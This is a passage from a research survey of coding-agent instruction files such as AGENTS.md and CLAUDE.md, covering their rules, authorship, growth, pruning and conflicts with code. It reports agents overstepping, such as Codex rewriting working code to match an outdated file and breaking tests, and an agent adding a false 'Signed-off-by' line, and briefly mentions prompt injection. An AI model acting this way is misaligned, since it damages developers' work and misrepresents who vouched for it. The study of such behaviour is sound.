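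Plain conventions are common. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) examined one instruction file from each of 100 popular projects and confirmed that 58 contained style rules of a kind that automatic checkers normally enforce. The file in Google's adk-python, for instance, specified two-space indentation and lines of at most 80 characters. The project's maintainers later moved that section to a separate file.

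Conventions and values can be hard to tell apart because the same rule can have different reasons behind it. Suppose a team indents with tabs because a partially sighted member can adjust their width. The rule reads like any other convention, and a newcomer who changes it to spaces has overridden a value without knowing it. A rule that every image needs a text description may come from concern for blind users, from a legal requirement, or from a test that fails without one. Some rules express both a convention and a value. Line 1 of the shop's file, "Run `npm test` before every commit", sets when to run the tests, but it also reflects a preference for working slowly over breaking something.

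A stated reason would often show which value a directive protects, but 74.0% of the directives in Zarzycki's census have none. This makes the values harder to count, and an agent that doesn't know what a rule protects can only guess whether an unusual case is an exception.

### Rules for the agent and for the file itself

Zarzycki's census covers all the content of the files, so it gives a better idea of how much of the text is about conduct. Zarzycki found instructions in 26.3% of popular repositories and divided their text into 341,852 statements, each containing one claim or instruction. Nearly every project with instructions has at least one rule. The rules concern the code in 88.7% of these projects, the workflow in 85.4%, and the agent's own conduct in 79.3%. The most common specific subject, checking the work before declaring it done, appears in about half of them.

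Rules about the instruction files themselves also appear in 52.7% of the projects. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from the zoonk project that tells AI agents to update the file "whenever they learn something new about this project". Whoever writes such a rule makes every later agent a potential co-author, since no developer has to ask for each addition.

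Language models did almost all the reading for the census. Anthropic's Haiku split the files into statements and coded them. A stronger model, Sonnet, coded a sample, and most of the headline shares come from 992 projects in that sample, weighted to represent the rest. As a check, Zarzycki coded 60 statements before seeing the models' answers. Excluding references, such as pointers to other documents, Zarzycki's codes matched the models' in 82–83% of cases on whether a statement was a description or a rule. They matched in only 43–50% of cases on its subject area, and in 32–37% on the specific subject.

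The census's main weakness is that the models agreed with each other much better than with the human reader, so their consistency doesn't prove that they read the files as a person would. But there was only one human reader, and two people might not have agreed much better on a list of 57 subjects, since one line in these files often both describes something and gives an order.

The weakness affects some results more than others. The finding that these files are full of rules is safe, but any ranking of the topics is much less so. The 79.3% figure for rules on conduct depends on how the models decided what a rule governs, and the share is 67.3% under a neighbouring category in the same census, "agent workflow and conduct". The blind check didn't cover the finding about missing reasons, though it is presumably easier to tell whether a sentence gives a reason than what it is about.

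### Security rules and what enforces them

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and based their main results on a sample of 332 that they labelled by hand. Two researchers labelled the sample independently, and a third settled disagreements. Testing instructions appeared in 75.9% of the files, but security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. They concluded that developers use the files to make agents functional but provide few guardrails for the quality of what the agents write.

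Later counts are higher, at least for security. Zarzycki applied the same categories to the popular projects in the census and, after correcting for over-labeling by the model, estimated 28% for security and 15% for performance. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found 29.9% for security and 33.6% for performance, averaged over four file formats. The studies sampled different projects, so the increase may not be a trend. Security is a minority topic in all three studies. Leaving it out isn't necessarily careless, because developers may handle security in other ways, such as code review or automatic scanners, as Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues note.

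When a file does contain a security rule, the rule usually works only if the model follows it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with Claude Code's built-in controls, including the `deny` permission setting, which blocks an action before the agent can take it. A language model picked out 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and looked for a control that could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 sentences. By the strictest standard, 4.4% of the rules had a matching control, and looser standards raised this to about 16%.

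Only one of two similar-looking rules among Yan's examples has a matching control. `deny` can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials", but no setting matches "Never commit secrets or tokens", because permission settings apply to commands and file paths, not to the contents of a commit. The strict and loose estimates differ because of rules such as publishing a package only when cutting a release. A control can block the publishing command or ask for confirmation every time, but it can't detect whether a release is under way.

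A rule's wording also doesn't indicate whether it has a matching control, since rules with "never", "do not" and "must" all had low and overlapping rates of matching controls. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a write-only channel because a developer who writes a security rule there gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. Somebody with little security experience could easily mistake the written rule for protection.

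The 4.4% does not count rules protected only by hooks or scanners. Yan excluded these because they need code or another tool, and did not check which projects had them. In the files that a practitioner read in full, the method found only about two thirds of the security rules, and most of the projects were obscure. The model's own estimate was 16.6% in the first collection of files and 25.1% in a second. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but in every estimate only a minority of rules had matching controls.

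The model found a control for 31.5% of the rules on destructive commands, but only 5.6% of the rules on personal data. These figures are rough, because the model and a human annotator often grouped the rules differently. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because software can recognise a command that deletes a database, while protecting customers' privacy requires judging what counts as private. If this holds more widely, the rules that most clearly express a value are also the hardest to enforce with a fixed control.

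### Disagreement inside one project

Some files contradict themselves. A language model flagged conflicting instructions in 28 of the 100 files that dos Santos and colleagues studied, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of these. For example, inkline's file gave the agent two locations for components, `packages/ui/components` in one section and `packages/components` in another. About four in five of the 16 files had at least 200 lines, which suggests authors lose track of what is already there. The researcher checked only the flagged files, so more of the 100 files may contain conflicts.

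Instructions are more likely to conflict in projects with several files. Shanto and colleagues looked for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, Copilot instructions and `.cursorrules` in 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from coding agents. Of the repositories with any such file, 42.2% in the more popular half had at least two formats, compared with 21.6% in the less popular half. They counted by filename, so a CLAUDE.md that only points to AGENTS.md would count as a second format. The number of projects with two independent texts is probably much lower, since only a quarter of the projects with both files in the census had separate content in each.

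Where AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md coexist, they cover nearly the same topics under different headings. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the median overlap was 0.929 for topics and 0.273 for headings. A developer who updates "Running tests" in one file can easily miss "Test commands" in the other. To see whether the advice itself agreed, two annotators compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different formats in the same repository:

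| Relation between the two sections | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
| Different but compatible guidance | 198 | 51.3% |
| Divergent guidance | 62 | 16.1% |
| Contradictory guidance | 0 | 0.0% |

Dawarich, an application that records where its users have been, has conflicting instruction files. Its AGENTS.md says to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires a different program, Biome. By default, Codex reads the first file and Claude Code reads the second, so developers' agents could reformat each other's work while following the project's rules.

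Shanto and colleagues found no contradictions, but they call two sections contradictory only if an agent can't follow both. Sections that name different formatters wouldn't count, because an agent can run both. However, half of the pairs covered different folders or components, so some of the 62 divergent pairs may be correct rules for different parts of a project.

The examples of conflict printed in these two studies all concern conventions for folders, formatters and package managers. Opposed values are harder to detect with the same methods. Projects openly differ from one another on whether to credit AI, but when people within one project disagree about it, their instructions can look consistent. Lines 3 and 4 of the shop's file would count as compatible, because an annotator would have to know what each author wanted to see the conflict, and neither line gives a reason.

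## What file histories show about who wrote the rules and how long they last

Lines 3 and 4 of the shop's file give no reasons, but somebody could look up the commits that added them. Researchers have used file histories to estimate how many rules came from people, tools or agents, and how long rules stay in a file. The histories are much better evidence of how long rules last than of who wrote them.

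### Traces of origin

For the census, Zarzycki treated each project's top-level AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as a single instruction set. Zarzycki counted the generator signatures, tool-inserted blocks and shared paragraphs in the text, as well as AI-marked commits. A commit is AI-marked if its message or author address names a coding agent, typically in a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

| What the text or the history shows | Instruction sets | Share |
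|---|---|---|
| Trace of a generator, a tool or shared text | 1,166 of 5,998 | 19.4% |
| AI-marked first commit | 1,054 of 5,942 | 17.7% |
| Either of the above | 1,967 of 5,942 | 33.1% |
| AI-marked commit at any time | 2,475 of 5,942 | 41.7% |
| Any edit after the first commit | 4,860 of 5,942 | 81.8% |

The 33.1% figure doesn't measure the share of files that machines wrote, because people rewrite generated files, and anyone who deletes the opening sentence that `/init` wrote removes the signature while keeping the rest. Commit marks are just as unreliable as evidence of who wrote a rule. A commit gets a mark when Claude commits a rule that a developer dictated word for word, but not when the developer asks a chatbot for ten rules and pastes them in by hand.

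Zarzycki found a mark of agent involvement on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that changed these files. Agents had some part in at least that share of commits, but they may have chosen a smaller share of the words, because some marked commits contain people's words.

The marks are also more informative about some tools than others. Among projects with any AI-marked commit in their latest 100 commits, 88.0% had one that named Claude. AI-marked commits created 22.7% of CLAUDE.md files but only 13.5% of AGENTS.md files. This difference may mean that Claude's users leave more of the writing to the agent, but it may equally mean that Claude Code marks its commits by default and some competitors don't.

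Of the projects with rules about commit messages, 7.5% forbid marks that credit an AI tool there, while 59 projects require them. Line 4 of the shop's file also forbids them. Once the agent obeys that line, later commits carry no mark. If one of those commits added line 6, a researcher counting marks would miss that an agent had worded the advice to skip failing tests.

About four in five instruction sets changed after their first commit, with little difference between those that had a generator's signature (82.4%) and those that didn't (81.7%), so a generated file is usually a first draft. Zarzycki contrasts this rate with earlier work by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, who found that half of the AGENTS.md files they studied had never changed. Generators' signatures are also less common in the most popular projects, at 9.4% of instruction sets compared with 17.1% in the least popular group.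 Popular projects may write more of their own rules, or they may have had more people to edit the signature out of the first sentence.

Moving text between files also hides its origin. In 396 projects, someone turned an existing CLAUDE.md into a pointer to AGENTS.md, and in 337 of these the CLAUDE.md had previously held its own content. About two thirds of the conversions happened in the commit that created AGENTS.md, so the rules were probably moved all at once. The new file's history starts at that commit, and anyone who reads only that history will see one person adding every rule on the same day, although several people may have written them.

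### How often agents edit the files

Agents' share of the edits seems to be rising. Sharma read the histories of the instruction files in the 100 repositories with the most stars, 52 of which had such files in November 2026. Under a counting rule much like Zarzycki's, agents had written 393 of the 2,573 commits to these files, or 15.3%. One project, garrytan/gstack, accounted for 101 of the 393, so Sharma also calculated the trend without it. Agents wrote 6% of the remaining commits in the last quarter of 2025, between 8% and 12% in each of the next three quarters, and 22% between 1 October and 27 November 2026.

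The jump to 22% comes from two months in a few dozen projects. Part of it could be better labelling, since the measured share rises when more tools sign their commits, even if agents write no more than before. Of the 292 AI-written commits outside garrytan/gstack, 196 came from Claude, 71 from Copilot, and the other 25 from all other tools or from commits that named no tool. Sharma regards the counts as a lower bound. Agents' edits were spread across many projects, though, with at least one in 33 of the 52.

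An agent can also change its instructions while working on something else. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 33,097 pull requests that coding agents had opened in repositories with more than 100 stars. AGENTS.md changed in 692 of them, CLAUDE.md in 362 and `copilot-instructions.md` in 287, which puts these files among the documentation files that agents changed most often. Still, at most about 4% of the pull requests changed any of the three. The numbers may depend heavily on a few projects, since one repository supplied 8,911 of the pull requests and the ten largest supplied 44.7%.

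A maintainer still had to accept these changes. Gao and Chen don't give a separate rate for instruction files, but maintainers merged 81.1% of the closed pull requests that touched any documentation, compared with 75.0% of those that changed only code. After accounting for the few repositories that dominate the data, this difference could be due to chance. If maintainers treat instruction files like other documentation, they merge most of the changes that agents propose to them.

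Gao and Chen also studied 557 recorded working sessions, in which they could see individual steps. Agents opened or searched for instruction files 545 times and created or edited them 526 times. These files include editor rules and skill files, which hold instructions for particular tasks. By contrast, agents consulted API references 37 times and wrote in them three times. The counts for reading and writing instruction files are close partly because the software usually loads these files at the start of a session, which isn't recorded as a reading. The 526 changes include a good deal of self-editing, in which an agent changes a file that will guide its own later behaviour.

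Across all kinds of documentation, Gao and Chen classified 70.2% of agents' interactions as self-initiated and 20.4% as following a user's instruction. However, they looked back only four steps for a trigger, so they would miss a request made at the start of a long session. They presumably also wouldn't count a standing rule such as zoonk's, which tells agents to update the file whenever they learn something, as a user's instruction. An agent following that rule would appear to act on its own initiative, even though a maintainer may have asked for the edit months earlier.

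### Why adding is easier than deleting

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, argues that deciding whether to keep a rule gets harder as people forget why it is there.

When an agent makes a mistake, a developer can easily add a rule against it, and the mistake may stop. But models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, so each new rule reduces reliability in all later sessions by an amount too small to notice.

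Deleting a rule is a gamble unless somebody knows what it is for. If the reason was that the agent kept using the wrong package manager, a developer can check fairly quickly whether it still does. Without the reason, the developer has to take the line out and see whether anything goes wrong, and even that can mislead. Suppose a file has three rules:

- A. Run all the tests before every commit.
- B. Never commit while a test is failing.
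- C. Indent with two spaces.

Suppose also that the team needs only two things, that the agent runs the tests before committing and that it indents correctly. Either A or B is enough to make it run the tests. The file has eight possible versions:

| Rules in the file | Does the agent run the tests? | Does it indent correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | Yes | Yes |
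| A and B | Yes | No |
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| None | No | No |

A developer might test a file with three rules, A, B and C, by removing one rule at a time. The file works without A and also works without B, but if the developer deletes both, the agent stops running the tests. To foresee this, the developer would have to test combinations of rules, and a file with n rules has 2^n of them. The median file in Chakrabarti's data held 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations.

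A careful developer can get by with far fewer tests than testing everything would require. After deleting rule A, the developer can test rule B again in the remaining file and will find that it is now necessary. With perfectly reliable tests, this takes one test per rule and never breaks anything, although it may not produce the shortest possible file. But real tests aren't reliable, because an agent may get something right nine times out of ten without the rule, or the rule may matter once a month.

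Having several authors makes the problem worse. If one colleague proposes deleting A and another proposes deleting B, each can test their change against the current file and get a good result, but a maintainer who merges both proposals removes both rules.

Chakrabarti then assumes that a maintainer deletes a rule only when two things are true: somebody can still recover the reason for it, and the rule turns out to be surplus. For a rule of age *a*, counted in commits to the file, the chance of deletion is roughly

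*h*(*a*) = e^(−*ba*) × *s*

where e^(−*ba*) is the chance that the reason is still recoverable, *b* is the rate of forgetting and *s* is the chance that the rule is surplus. Chakrabarti's estimates from real files are 0.222 for *b* and 0.072 for *s*. At that rate of forgetting, half of the remaining reasons are gone after about three commits.

A new rule then has a 5.8% chance of deletion at the first commit after it arrives, 4.6% at the second and 3.7% at the third. The chance shrinks so quickly that 74.5% of rules are never individually deleted. If it stayed at 5% per commit, every rule would eventually be deleted, and a file that gained one rule per commit would level off at about 20 rules. With a shrinking chance, the file never levels off, because it keeps about three of every four rules added. Chakrabarti calls this "catastrophic remembering", after catastrophic forgetting, in which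 a neural network loses old skills while it learns new ones.

### What happened to 247,694 instructions

To test the model, Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. Software split each version of a file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. When checked against 50 hand-labelled pairs of versions, the software made no false matches and found 93.3% of the true ones.

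The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226% over the file's life. The median file grew by only about 19%, so a minority of files that grew far more must account for much of that average. Of the repositories with more than one version, 64.3% gained instructions and 26.6% lost some. Growth is therefore more common than shrinkage, but Chakrabarti's claim that the files grow "without bound" is too strong for the typical file.

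As the model predicts, an instruction's risk of deletion fell as it got older. This doesn't fit the explanation that maintainers mostly deleted rules because they were out of date, since older rules should then have been at greater risk. The effect of age also remained when Chakrabarti controlled for file size, so a fixed amount of pruning time spread over a longer file doesn't fully explain it.

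Another explanation, that bad rules are removed early and old ones remain because they are worth keeping, is harder to rule out. Chakrabarti compared a model of this explanation with the forgetting model, using a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. The main method of combining the repositories gave 0.815 for forgetting and −0.482 for the rival, while a second method gave 0.658 and 0.543. Forgetting fits better under both methods, but the gap is much smaller under the second, so the question should not be treated as settled.

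Deletions give more direct evidence. Authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did (95% interval 1.09 to 1.63). In a stricter comparison, between instructions in the same section at the same commit, authors deleted their own 1.16 times as often as other people's. This would be expected if authors remember why they wrote an instruction, but also if people hesitate, out of politeness, to delete a colleague's rule even when they know what it is for.

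On either explanation, a rule is likely to last longer when its author isn't around. The outside contributor who proposed line 5 may never come back to the shop's repository, and the session in which the agent worded line 6 has ended. By Chakrabarti's reasoning, the lines that nobody on the team composed should be the hardest for the team to remove. The comparison of authors doesn't test this for agents specifically, but it would be worth testing, especially as experiments can show whether agents keep obeying such rules once the rules are out of date.

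### Wholesale rewrites

Most instructions that disappear are removed in bulk. Chakrabarti counts a commit as a rewrite if it removes at least 75% of a file's instructions, and 67.2% of all disappearances happened in such commits. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Nearly a third of the rewrites left the file empty.

Some of the lost instructions were probably just reworded, because in a third of rewrites the new text replaced at least half of the old, and the matching software can't always tell a rewording from a deletion. The pattern still fits the theory well. A maintainer needs a reason to remove one old rule, but one who is tired of the whole file can start again without judging each rule.

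The commit messages rarely identify what was wrong with the old file. Chakrabarti examined the subject lines of 1,018 rewrite commits and found complaints that the file was too long or needed trimming in 5.0% of them, and no complaints that it had stopped working.

The files start growing again after a rewrite. For 52 files, Chakrabarti had ten commits on either side of the first rewrite. These files had been growing by 2.8% per commit, lost 73.1% of their instructions in the rewrite, and then grew by 4.8% per commit. The faster growth is less certain than the growth itself, since it didn't appear under one of the three definitions of a rewrite that Chakrabarti tried. Some of the added instructions restated ones that the file had held before, and 60% of these restored something deleted in a rewrite. Teams apparently delete some rules they still need, then add them back when the agent repeats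 its mistakes.

At the end of September 2026, according to Sharma, OpenAI deleted the top-level AGENTS.md and all the other local guidance for agents from its own Codex repository. OpenAI does not appear to have explained this publicly. Its *harness engineering* describes an earlier attempt at "one big AGENTS.md" that failed partly because the file crowded out the task and the code, and recommends giving the agent a map instead of a manual.

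That would explain a shorter file better than no file at all. Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, a post from the same month, explains the deletion slightly better. It argues that newer models no longer need much of the guidance that older ones did, and that users should revisit the bloated instructions they have accumulated. OpenAI's developers may have taken the same view of their own repository, or they may have moved the guidance somewhere else. An outsider can't learn from the deletion alone whether a particular deleted rule still matters.

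### Writing the reason down

If forgetting is the problem, people could address it by recording the reason for a rule when they add it. Few do this in a form that Chakrabarti's software could detect, since only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". A hand check suggested that 1.5% stated the failure they were meant to fix.

These figures seem to conflict with Zarzycki's finding that 26.0% of directives had a reason. Most of the difference probably comes from how each study defined a reason. Zarzycki had a language model judge each statement in context, and a model can recognise "the old client is deprecated" as a reason. Chakrabarti searched for set phrases inside single instructions, which could easily miss a reason given in the next sentence. Chakrabarti was also looking for something narrower, the event that led somebody to write the rule. The two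 agree better on that point, since few projects in the census ever mention an incident.

The Linux kernel has a good example of a useful reason. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* reported that the developer Sasha Levin proposed the file after testing two agents without it. One added a "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to vouch for a contribution, although no person had signed off. It also credited itself in its own format instead of the kernel's standard one. The other did not credit AI at all. With the file in place, both followed the kernel's rules.

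A future maintainer can repeat that test and, if new agents behave correctly without the file, delete it with some confidence. But the proposed file contained only a link to the kernel's README, so a maintainer who opened only AGENTS.md would not find the reason for the file, which is in the proposal.

Files with at least one reason phrase had a third fewer rewrites than others of similar size and age. This doesn't show that the reasons caused the difference, because teams that explain their rules may be more careful in general. Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment based on IFEval, a public set of requests whose requirements a program can check, such as using no commas or writing a certain number of paragraphs. Chakrabarti hid the original instructions but kept the checks, and a language model acting as maintainer had to work out a prompt that would satisfy them.

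Each round had the same steps:

1. One model carried out a task under the current prompt.
2. Software checked two of the hidden requirements and reported any failure vaguely, for instance that the response had the wrong number of sentences.
3. A fresh copy of the maintainer, with no memory of earlier rounds, could add instructions or delete them, but not reword them.

In one condition, the maintainer also attached a comment to each new instruction. The comment recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, and what would prove the guess wrong. These comments were visible to later maintainers but not to the model doing the task.

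After 51 rounds on 184 such problems, the prompts without comments had 211.3% more instructions than the originals, and those with comments had 1.4% more. Both kinds of prompt satisfied 44.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% for the original instructions in a separate check. The comments kept the prompts from growing much but did not help the maintainer find the right rules. The original prompts were tiny, averaging 2.2 instructions, and Chakrabarti ran this version of the experiment only once.

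Shorter runs show that the content of the comments matters. When maintainers read comments from unrelated problems, their prompts shrank just as much but satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements than with the right comments. A short prompt can evidently result from careless deletion as well as from good judgement. In another run, replacing the structured comments with free-form notes eliminated 99.4% of the benefit, which suggests that a casual note such as "added after last week's outage" may do little to keep a file tidy.

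Stronger maintainers wrote much longer prompts. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended 15 rounds with 67.7% more instructions than the originals, and Claude Opus 5, the most capable model in the test, ended with 571.9% more. Comments reduced this growth most for Opus, by 351.3 percentage points, but its prompts still ended at more than three times the original length.

Chakrabarti also tried the method on instruction files from 11 real repositories. Developers had rewritten each file wholesale, which allowed a comparison between their cuts and a model's. Claude Opus 5.5 read the history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for each instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned the old file, once with those reasons and once without. Another model attempted 37 coding tasks under each version, and two AI judges scored how many of the applicable instructions in the developers' rewritten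 file that model had followed.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developers' rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the developers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Model's pruning, without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Model's pruning, with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The headline improvement of 17.7% is the difference between the model's two prunings. The gain over leaving the file alone was only 2.1 percentage points. The test covered a single round of pruning, and the judges sometimes disagreed about whether an instruction applied at all. Chakrabarti labelled 25 of their disagreements by hand, agreeing with one judge 22 times and with the other twice. The reasons were also reconstructions, and a model that reads old commits can produce a plausible reason for a rule even when it isn't the one the author had.

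Teams that want to try this with Claude Code can put reasons in HTML comments, which Claude Code removes before loading a CLAUDE.md. Hiding the comments from the working agent seems worthwhile. When Chakrabarti also showed them to the model doing the task, the prompts ended up 28.5% longer than the originals, instead of about the same length, and satisfied no more of the requirements.

The most serious gap in this evidence concerns rules against rare events. The experiment had frequent feedback and requirements that never changed, and Chakrabarti notes that it left out instructions that seldom apply. A rule against committing passwords might go a year without preventing anything, and a maintainer who judges it by recent failures will think it unnecessary. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning. Line 3 of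 the shop's file, on disclosing AI use, would need a similar exemption, because no test fails when an agent ignores it.

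## What experiments show when instructions conflict

When the shop's agent loads its six lines, nothing in the text identifies line 3 as the team's decision or line 6 as advice from an earlier session, so the agent can't rank conflicting lines by author. AI companies train their models to rank text by how it reaches the model, which can lead an agent to follow an outdated rule over working code.

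### The priority that makers prescribe

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Under its "chain of command", a model obeys developers and users except for certain kinds of request, such as help with a violent act. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. OpenAI's own rules rank highest, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Text that a tool returns, including the contents of any file the agent opens, has no authority of its own. When instructions at the same level conflict, according to thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions take precedence over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones.

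*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Part of it covers how Claude should help its different "principals", which are Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users.

Developer, operator and user are roles, whereas a project file is text that several people may have written. Its standing depends on the message in which the agent's software delivers it. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), Claude Code and Codex both put the user-level file and then the project file into a user message. Of the two, only Claude Code adds a preamble telling the model that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior".

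| Text | How it reaches the model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The tool maker's instructions | System prompt | Above the user |
| User-level, project and private instruction files | User message | The user's |
| The developer's request | User message | The user's |
| Code, and any document the agent opens | Tool output | None of its own |

Models learn this order, called the instruction hierarchy, in training. Tool output comes last to protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides commands in a web page or file for an agent to find.

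In Claude Code, an IT department's managed rules rank no higher than one developer's private note, although Anthropic used to say that files higher in the hierarchy take precedence.

The same text can also carry different authority on two machines. If a developer's CLAUDE.local.md keeps the shop's AGENTS.md from loading, Claude may still open AGENTS.md while exploring the project, but it then reads the team's rules as tool output. A command written in `docs/mirrors.md` should carry no weight, because that file is only a document. But line 5 tells the agent to use whatever mirror the document lists, so an address there has much of the force of an instruction.

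*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the official order of precedence. The study took four pairs of incompatible style rules, put the two rules of each pair in different places, and then swapped them so that neither had an advantage. In the 889 runs with a clear outcome, system prompts, project files and user requests tied for first, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions.

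Under the Model Spec, a system prompt should outrank a project file, so the tie departs from the spec. But this was a pilot with nine older models, only six of which individually showed the full ordering, and rank may affect a model's behavior less when the instructions conflict over style.

The swap matters because an agent may appear to obey a rule when it would have done the same thing anyway. In Huang and colleagues' main test of 12 models, every model scored lower on rules that went against its unprompted habits than on all rules overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

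### Outdated files and working code

Existing code is good evidence of how a team works, even though it isn't an instruction. If a team moves from `print` to a logging library but forgets to update the line in CLAUDE.md that requires `print`, every agent gets conflicting information about which to use. Instruction files go out of date in well-run projects too. Xu and Wu found an AGENTS.md in the Codex repository that, for 24 days, included an instruction to update a document somebody had already deleted. They also cite Treude and Baltes, who found that 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

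Xu and Wu tested agents on 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing set of tests, an outdated instruction file and a request for a new feature. The feature required four or five choices between two conventions, one followed by the existing code and the other prescribed by the file. There were 16 kinds of choice, including how to report errors and how to store amounts of money. For each kind, the file prescribed one convention in some projects and the opposite in others, such as `print` or logging, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the overall result.

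Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) worked on every project with and without an extra sentence in the user-level instruction file. The sentence was an instruction to follow the conventions in the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list the disagreements in the final reply. Everything was run twice, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified the agents' choices, and another model, which was not given the condition, judged whether each reply mentioned a conflict.

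Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. The rest matched neither.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
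| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code, but in the runs where it reported the conflict, it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. One reply lists four existing modules and says their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", so the agent had evidently read the code and treated it as wrong. A developer who reads the reply can correct the file, but by then the agent has already written the feature.

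Codex usually followed the file without comment. In 20 runs it also changed working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines across nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one of these, AGENTS.md specified plain text constants where the code had a structure called `Column`. Codex replaced the structure, and the original tests could no longer import it.

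On money and configuration, however, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices. One plausible reason is that mixing `print` and logging only makes a program untidy, while storing some prices in cents and others in fractions of a dollar leads to wrong sums.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in an earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They gave agents a written engineering standard and code that contradicted it. Across 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested decision, even when it prescribed the worse practice, such as calculating money in floating-point numbers, which introduces rounding errors.

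Mohammadi and colleagues then measured what a bad standard costs, with ten trials in each of three conditions:

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the good code | 100% |
| Only the good code | 33% |
| A standard that prescribed the worse practice | 0% |

They conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than keeping it. That follows from the last two rows, but an agent with only good code to imitate still got two thirds of the decisions wrong. Correcting the file would be much better, but somebody has to know which lines are wrong, and Chakrabarti's work on file histories suggests that often nobody does.

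Xu and Wu argue that models follow the file over the code because of the instruction hierarchy. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, and models have learned to rank instructions higher. As evidence, Xu and Wu note that adding one statement about which source should prevail nearly reversed the result, though the file, its wording and its position were the same in both conditions.

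A simpler explanation also fits the evidence. A written standard describes how code *should* look, and teams often write one because their existing code falls short of it. A new employee who found a rule requiring `print` and a program full of logging might also assume that the program was out of date. An explicit statement that the code takes precedence would correct the employee, just as it corrected the agents. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to deliver the same rule as tool output, for instance in an ordinary document that the agent opens. Xu and Wu kept the rule in the instruction file throughout, and Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading was responsible.

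### One person's private sentence

The sentence that changed the agents' behaviour was in the user-level file, which colleagues never see. Two developers on one team with identical copies of the repository could therefore get `print` from one agent and logging from the other, and the commits wouldn't show why.

The sentence also prevailed even though the user-level file comes before the project file, so a rule that later instructions take precedence would favour the project. Xu and Wu explain that the sentence addresses exactly this case, a disagreement between documentation and code, whereas "Use `print`" is about output. The rest of the project file, such as its build commands, stays in force.

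In their experiment this was an improvement, because the file was always the outdated source. In a real project the file may be newer than the code. Suppose the shop's team decides to stop writing customers' addresses to its logs and adds a rule to AGENTS.md, but has not yet cleaned up the old modules. If a developer's private file contains Xu and Wu's sentence, the agent might keep logging addresses because the existing code does. The developer would then have overridden the team's rule without meaning to, and perhaps without having read it. The agent would probably mention the inconsistency at the end. It might also treat privacy as more than a convention, but the study doesn't test that.

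So the sentence is a good default for conventions but a risky one for standing values. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages", which an agent can check against the code. A team can reduce the risk by making clear which kind of line it is writing. A line like "Stop logging addresses; older modules still do it and we are replacing them" would be much harder to misunderstand. The team could also put the default sentence into its own AGENTS.md, where everybody can see and argue about it, although Xu and Wu tested it only at the user level.

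They also suggest that makers of coding agents build the rule into the system prompt. This would help people who have never heard of the problem. A company outside the project would also then decide for every team whether old code or a written rule prevails.

The sentence doesn't help with line 6 of the shop's file. No existing code contradicts the advice to skip the payments tests, so an agent would keep following that advice even after someone had fixed the tests. The line is partly a description ("Tests in payments/ are unreliable"), but the agent could check it only by running the tests several times, and under line 6 it must give up after two failures.

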